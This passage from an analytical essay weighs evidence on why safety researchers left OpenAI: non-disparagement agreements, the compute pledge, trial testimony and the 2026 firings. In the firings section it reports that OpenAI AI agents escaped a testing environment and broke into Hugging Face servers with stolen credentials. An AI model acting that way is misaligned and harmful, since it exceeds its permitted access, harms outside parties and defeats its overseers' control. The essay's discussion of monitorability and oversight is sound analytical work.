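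Even with these corrections, loss of priority remains the most likely explanation. With 19% in place of 1.4% and everything else unchanged, its probability is still about 74%, because Leike's reasons fit ordinary turnover so badly. A more serious problem is that the table treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, when two of them could both be true. The board dispute may have caused safety to lose priority, since the team lost its strongest advocate as a result.

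### Do departures predict trouble at other companies?

Company boards provide better evidence. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, studied 7,154 departures of independent directors from US companies between 1999 and 2010. Most were unremarkable, and many directors had reached retirement age. The researchers therefore built a statistical model to predict who would leave, and counted a departure as a surprise if the model had given the director more than a 75% chance of staying another year.

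In the year after a director's surprise departure, companies were more likely to restate their earnings, face a securities fraud lawsuit or make a bad acquisition. Their shares returned roughly 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points less per month than those of companies that had lost no directors. The researchers found no such increase in bad events after expected departures.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues tested whether losing a good director causes the trouble by looking at 124 directors who had died, since a death is a sudden loss unrelated to what the director knew about the company. Performance did not worsen after these deaths. The researchers concluded that directors who leave unexpectedly tend to see trouble coming and get out to protect their reputations or avoid the extra work.

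A head of alignment has a similar reason to leave before something goes wrong. But independent directors are part-timers who lose fairly little by giving up a seat, and the bad events in the study hurt shareholders. The study did not examine whether companies neglect safety. It slightly supports the fallout explanation, because directors were about 26% more likely to leave in the year after a chief executive left. An increase of that size would raise the 1.4% in the example only to about 3.5%. But Sutskever had helped fire a chief executive who then came back, which probably unsettles people more than an ordinary succession.

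Fahlenbrach and colleagues also mention research by Bar-Hava and others, who found that directors generally do not give their true reasons for leaving. This is a reason to be equally cautious about Leike's thread and Sutskever's warm farewell.

### What was silence worth?

A similar calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why the exit agreements mattered so much to outsiders. Suppose leavers who are free to speak stay silent 40% of the time if their lab neglects safety and 90% if it doesn't. An outsider who starts at even odds and sees one of them stay silent should become 69% confident that the lab doesn't neglect safety. Five silent leavers, if they decided independently, would raise the odds to 58 to 1.

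Suppose instead that an agreement binds departing employees, so that 95% stay silent after leaving a bad lab and 98% after leaving a good one. One silent departure then raises the outsider's probability that the lab is good from 50% to 51%, and five raise it only to 54%. Because OpenAI kept the agreements secret, outsiders had been interpreting silence as if the first set of numbers applied.

Departing staff could still convey something by how they said goodbye. James Miller, one of the commenters Mowshowitz quotes, thought Leike must have known how people would interpret "I resigned" without the customary line about what an honour it had been. Sutskever had praised the company, which Lukas Gloor took to mean that he had either given in to pressure or was not very worried. A promise not to criticise a company doesn't require anyone to praise it, so Sutskever's praise is somewhat better evidence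 of his views than silence would have been.

In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the LessWrong user aysja (2024) proposed a way to find out which former employees were still bound by non-disparagement agreements. Those who were free to criticise the company would say so publicly, which would make the silence of the others more conspicuous. The idea came from the "warrant canary", a notice some internet companies post saying that they have never received a secret government demand for user data, and take down if they get one. Using an incomplete list of former staff, aysja estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements. Only five had publicly reported being released. Some of the possible signatories held senior jobs in AI policy or safety testing, including at the US and UK government institutes that evaluate AI models.

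At least three of the few people who had never been bound by a non-disparagement agreement had criticised OpenAI publicly: Kokotajlo, Krueger and Geoffrey Irving, a former safety researcher there. This fits the idea that people who leave a troubled lab speak up if they are free to, but the sample is biased, because someone who expects to criticise a company has more reason to refuse to sign, as Kokotajlo did.

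Piper replied that the low number of people publicly confirming their release meant little, since most people who got the email had said nothing in public. About half a dozen people she had spoken to before the releases all told her later that OpenAI had released them. By her account, people who signed before 2019 did not reliably get the email but could get a release by asking. People with mutual clauses were not released, including Sutskever and probably the former OpenAI staff who led Anthropic. Outsiders therefore still could not infer anything from Sutskever's later silence about the company.

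In the replies to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, another former employee wrote that OpenAI had released them from the promise not to criticise the company but not from the promise to keep the agreement secret. Announcing the release might itself have been a breach, so the former employee had to ask HR for permission to mention it.

Jacob Hilton, who had also signed, thought aysja had misread part of the agreement. The post described the agreement as barring anything that might make OpenAI less valuable, which could include helping to regulate the company. Hilton thought the noninterference clause forbade only stealing OpenAI's business relationships. He also doubted that policy and safety officials had felt very constrained, since publicly disparaging a company is rarely part of their job. Others answered that the public can't tell whether an official is holding back, and that a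 secret promise to a company is a conflict of interest even if it changes no one's behaviour.

The most useful reply came from Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who led research at METR, a group that tests AI models. She had signed the agreement but could not recall fear of a financial penalty affecting her decisions, and had assumed that it didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. But she thought many researchers, herself included, felt unable to criticise AI labs openly. In her experience, ordinary confidentiality agreements were a bigger reason, because they cover anything a person saw inside the company. Labs can also become less keen to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. And many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

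If Barnes is right, silence was less informative than it would be under the 40% and 90% figures above, even for people who had signed nothing. If these other pressures kept 80% of such people quiet after leaving a bad lab and 92% after leaving a good one, one person's silence would raise an outsider's confidence that the lab was good from 50% to only about 53%. Releasing people from the clause would then not have made their silence much more reassuring.

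## Did later evidence bear out what the leavers said?

In May 2024, outsiders had little evidence beyond the leavers' own statements. Since then, reporters have published a figure for the computing power that Superalignment received, and former OpenAI directors and employees have testified about the company under oath. OpenAI has also fired three more safety researchers in a dispute that resembles the one over Aschenbrenner.

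### The promised computing power

In 2023, OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The 20% therefore applied to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not to whatever it bought later. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would spread the total over the four years. The pledge might have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

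OpenAI also promised the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not to one team. It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so in principle it could have counted the computing power they used towards the 20%.

Kahn's half a dozen sources agreed that the team never got anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more before the next budget could ask for "flex" capacity. The sources said the leadership routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. The team still published its weak-to-strong research in December 2023, but one source said the shortage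 had held back its more ambitious ideas.

Nearly two years later, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker*, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told them it had received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team said most of that was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

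OpenAI disputes the researchers' belief that it was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, but that denial doesn't cover the figure of 1% to 2%.

The 20% and the 1% to 2% aren't comparable, because the pledge was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, while the lower figure is a share of the company's total, which was presumably growing. If the total had doubled by early 2024, 2% of it would equal 4% of the July 2023 amount. That isn't far below the 5% a year needed to deliver the pledge evenly over four years, and if OpenAI meant to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year, the team was on schedule. But these generous readings are hard to reconcile with what Murati reportedly said, since an executive who planned to deliver later would have told Leike to wait. OpenAI closed the team after ten months, so it never had to show which reading it intended.

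The team had only about 25 people when OpenAI closed it, so Kahn's article and *The New Yorker*'s may share some sources and can't be treated as fully independent. Even so, Leike had said only that his team was sometimes short of computing power, and the later accounts describe something considerably worse. They also weaken the idea that the shortage was only a result of the board dispute. If the commitment was never realistic, the team would have run short even with Sutskever there to argue for it, as one of Kahn's sources had said.

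### Trust in Altman

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024 for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, and several people who had been close to the events of 2023 and 2024 testified.

Sutskever testified on 11 May that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying" (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). The document he wrote ran to 52 pages. He confirmed that Altman's conduct had included "undermining and pitting executives against one another", and said it was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. He also confirmed that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the November 2023 vote.

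By that timeline, Sutskever was already considering Altman's removal when he signed the Superalignment announcement. Six months after the vote, he left and posted that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI under Altman and the other leaders. No contract required this praise, but it turned out to be very weak evidence of his views.

Sutskever may have changed his mind in between, because he had publicly regretted the firing and voted to reinstate Altman. But in court two years later, he described Altman's conduct in much the same terms as before. He had other reasons to be polite in 2024, including his mutual nondisparagement agreement and a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion by the time of the trial. The stake makes his testimony somewhat more credible, since harming the company could cost him money, but he now runs a competitor, Safe Superintelligence.

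Two other directors who had voted to fire Altman supported parts of this account. In a video deposition reported by the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Tasha McCauley said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She also accused Altman of misleading people about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. Helen Toner, however, testified that the board was worried mainly about Altman's leadership and his relationships with investors, rather than ChatGPT's safety.

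A chief executive could mislead the board and still fund safety research, so Toner's testimony supports Kokotajlo, who said he had lost trust in the leadership, more directly than it supports Leike, who had complained about priorities.

*The New Yorker* describes one clash between Leike and Altman, about three months before Leike resigned. Altman had been planning a chip venture that would need trillions of dollars, and many employees learned of it from the press. He told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". Leike sent him a message urging him not to suggest falsely that those teams had approved the venture.

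An older complaint came from Dario Amodei, who left in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project that gets close to AGI and to help it instead. Amodei had made Altman agree to protect that promise in a deal with Microsoft, but then found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. By Amodei's account, he read the provision aloud to Altman, who denied that it existed until a colleague confirmed it. Altman says he doesn't remember this. Amodei is now a direct competitor, so he is hardly neutral, but his complaint predates the board dispute by years, so the dispute can't have caused it.

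Altman rejected the accusations. He testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him as saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

Sam Altman's defenders could once also cite the law firm that reviewed his firing and cleared him. But Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*, which summarises the *New Yorker* investigation, reports that the firm released no written report and reached no clear findings on his integrity. Six people involved said the inquiry seemed designed to limit transparency.

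### Products and long-term safety work

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the AGI Readiness team, gave the testimony closest to Leike's line about "shiny products." She told the jury that OpenAI came to focus less on research and more on commercial products during her years there. Both teams working on long-term risks were gone by the end of 2024. OpenAI let their members look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. She thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that work, and worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less safety experience than the ones they replaced.

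Musk's lawyers had called Campbell, but not everything she said helped him. She testified that xAI, Musk's AI company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. This is compatible with her complaint, since OpenAI could neglect long-term work and still do more than xAI. She also said she had supported Altman's return in November 2023 only because she feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart, so staff support for him that week evidently did not always reflect confidence in him.

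*The New Yorker* reports an incident from before the board dispute, which fits Leike's view that the decline had gone on for years. Microsoft had launched an early version of ChatGPT in India before finishing a mandatory safety review, and Altman did not mention this in many hours of board briefings. McCauley learned of it when an employee pulled her aside as she left a meeting. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the breach "was kind of completely ignored".

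The best evidence against the leavers' claims came from J. Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. He testified, "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety." He said that about 200 people worked on safety at the company.

That number looks very different from Kokotajlo's estimate of 16 people in August 2024. The estimates are almost two years apart and cover different work. Kokotajlo counted only people working on the safety of AGI. Kolter included the teams that build guardrails, write rules for the models' behaviour, test for dangerous capabilities and investigate misuse. His examples of safeguards were training a model to answer appropriately and monitoring how people use it after release. Both men could be right if OpenAI expanded its work on current models while its long-term research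 shrank, which is roughly what Campbell described. Kolter also arrived after Leike had left, so he could not say from experience whether Leike's complaint was fair at the time.

### What the verdict settled

OpenAI won the case on 18 May 2026. The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

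The jury did not rule on the merits, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, so it never decided whether Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust or unjustly enriched themselves. It also did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

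Even a verdict on the merits would have revealed little about the resignations, because Musk's claims concerned donations and the company's structure. The judge had told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as quoted in The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. The testimony is more useful. Witnesses gave it under oath and lawyers could challenge it, though each side chose witnesses who would help its case.

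### The firings of 2026

By 2 October 2026, OpenAI had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), an internal investigation found that they had mishandled sensitive information, some of which may have gone to an outside safety organisation.

In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, the testing group that Beth Barnes led, to investigate, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers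 in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Korbak, Wang and Balesni defended themselves in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch problems. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything, had kept his managers informed and had understood that senior people supported the work.

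The complaint about Wang seems to have been different. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting and, by her account, had asked the IT department to remove that access, but it did not. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three denied being the source of a press leak about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

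It matters whether the policies were clear, but outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI did not explain publicly which rules Korbak and colleagues had broken. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its internal rules as it went along. A company investigating a break-in at another firm has good reasons to control what information its staff share. But Aschenbrenner had also said that he removed sensitive material before showing a document to outside researchers, and OpenAI had also denied that raising concerns led to his dismissal. More than two years later, the company and its safety staff still disagreed about what staff could share with outsiders.

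David Robinson also resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, over its safety culture.

### Evidence in OpenAI's favour

Some of the best evidence against a steady decline comes from the people OpenAI had just fired. Korbak and colleagues wrote that until the week of the firings, they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that OpenAI encouraged them to draw on independent safety organisations. They were "immensely proud" to have been part of the team. This praise helps their own case, because if such openness was normal, talking to METR was probably within the rules. Still, Leike and Kokotajlo seem unlikely to have described OpenAI this way in 2024.

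The letter also mentions Altman's public commitment, made on 12 September 2026, to give independent evaluators ongoing access to OpenAI, similar to an employee's. This was much more specific than anything he and Brockman had offered in reply to Leike. But the 20% pledge was also specific, and the three researchers worried that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to back out of the access commitment.

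Safety researchers also kept joining the company. Wang returned in 2025 after leading a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, and Balesni had helped start Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive people. They knew the field well and presumably had other options. If resigning is a sign of distrust, joining is a sign of trust, though a weaker one, because some people join a lab they consider careless in the hope of improving it.

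Safety tests on OpenAI's models can't confirm or refute Leike's complaint, which was about how the company set its priorities and whether it was preparing for much stronger models. A test measures how one finished model behaves on a fixed set of tasks. A company can get good results without caring much about long-term risk, because customers don't want an agent that misbehaves, and even a careful company can get bad results if the problem is hard enough. How much computing power OpenAI gives its alignment researchers would be better evidence of how it makes decisions, as would a profitable launch that it delayed because a safety review wasn't finished.
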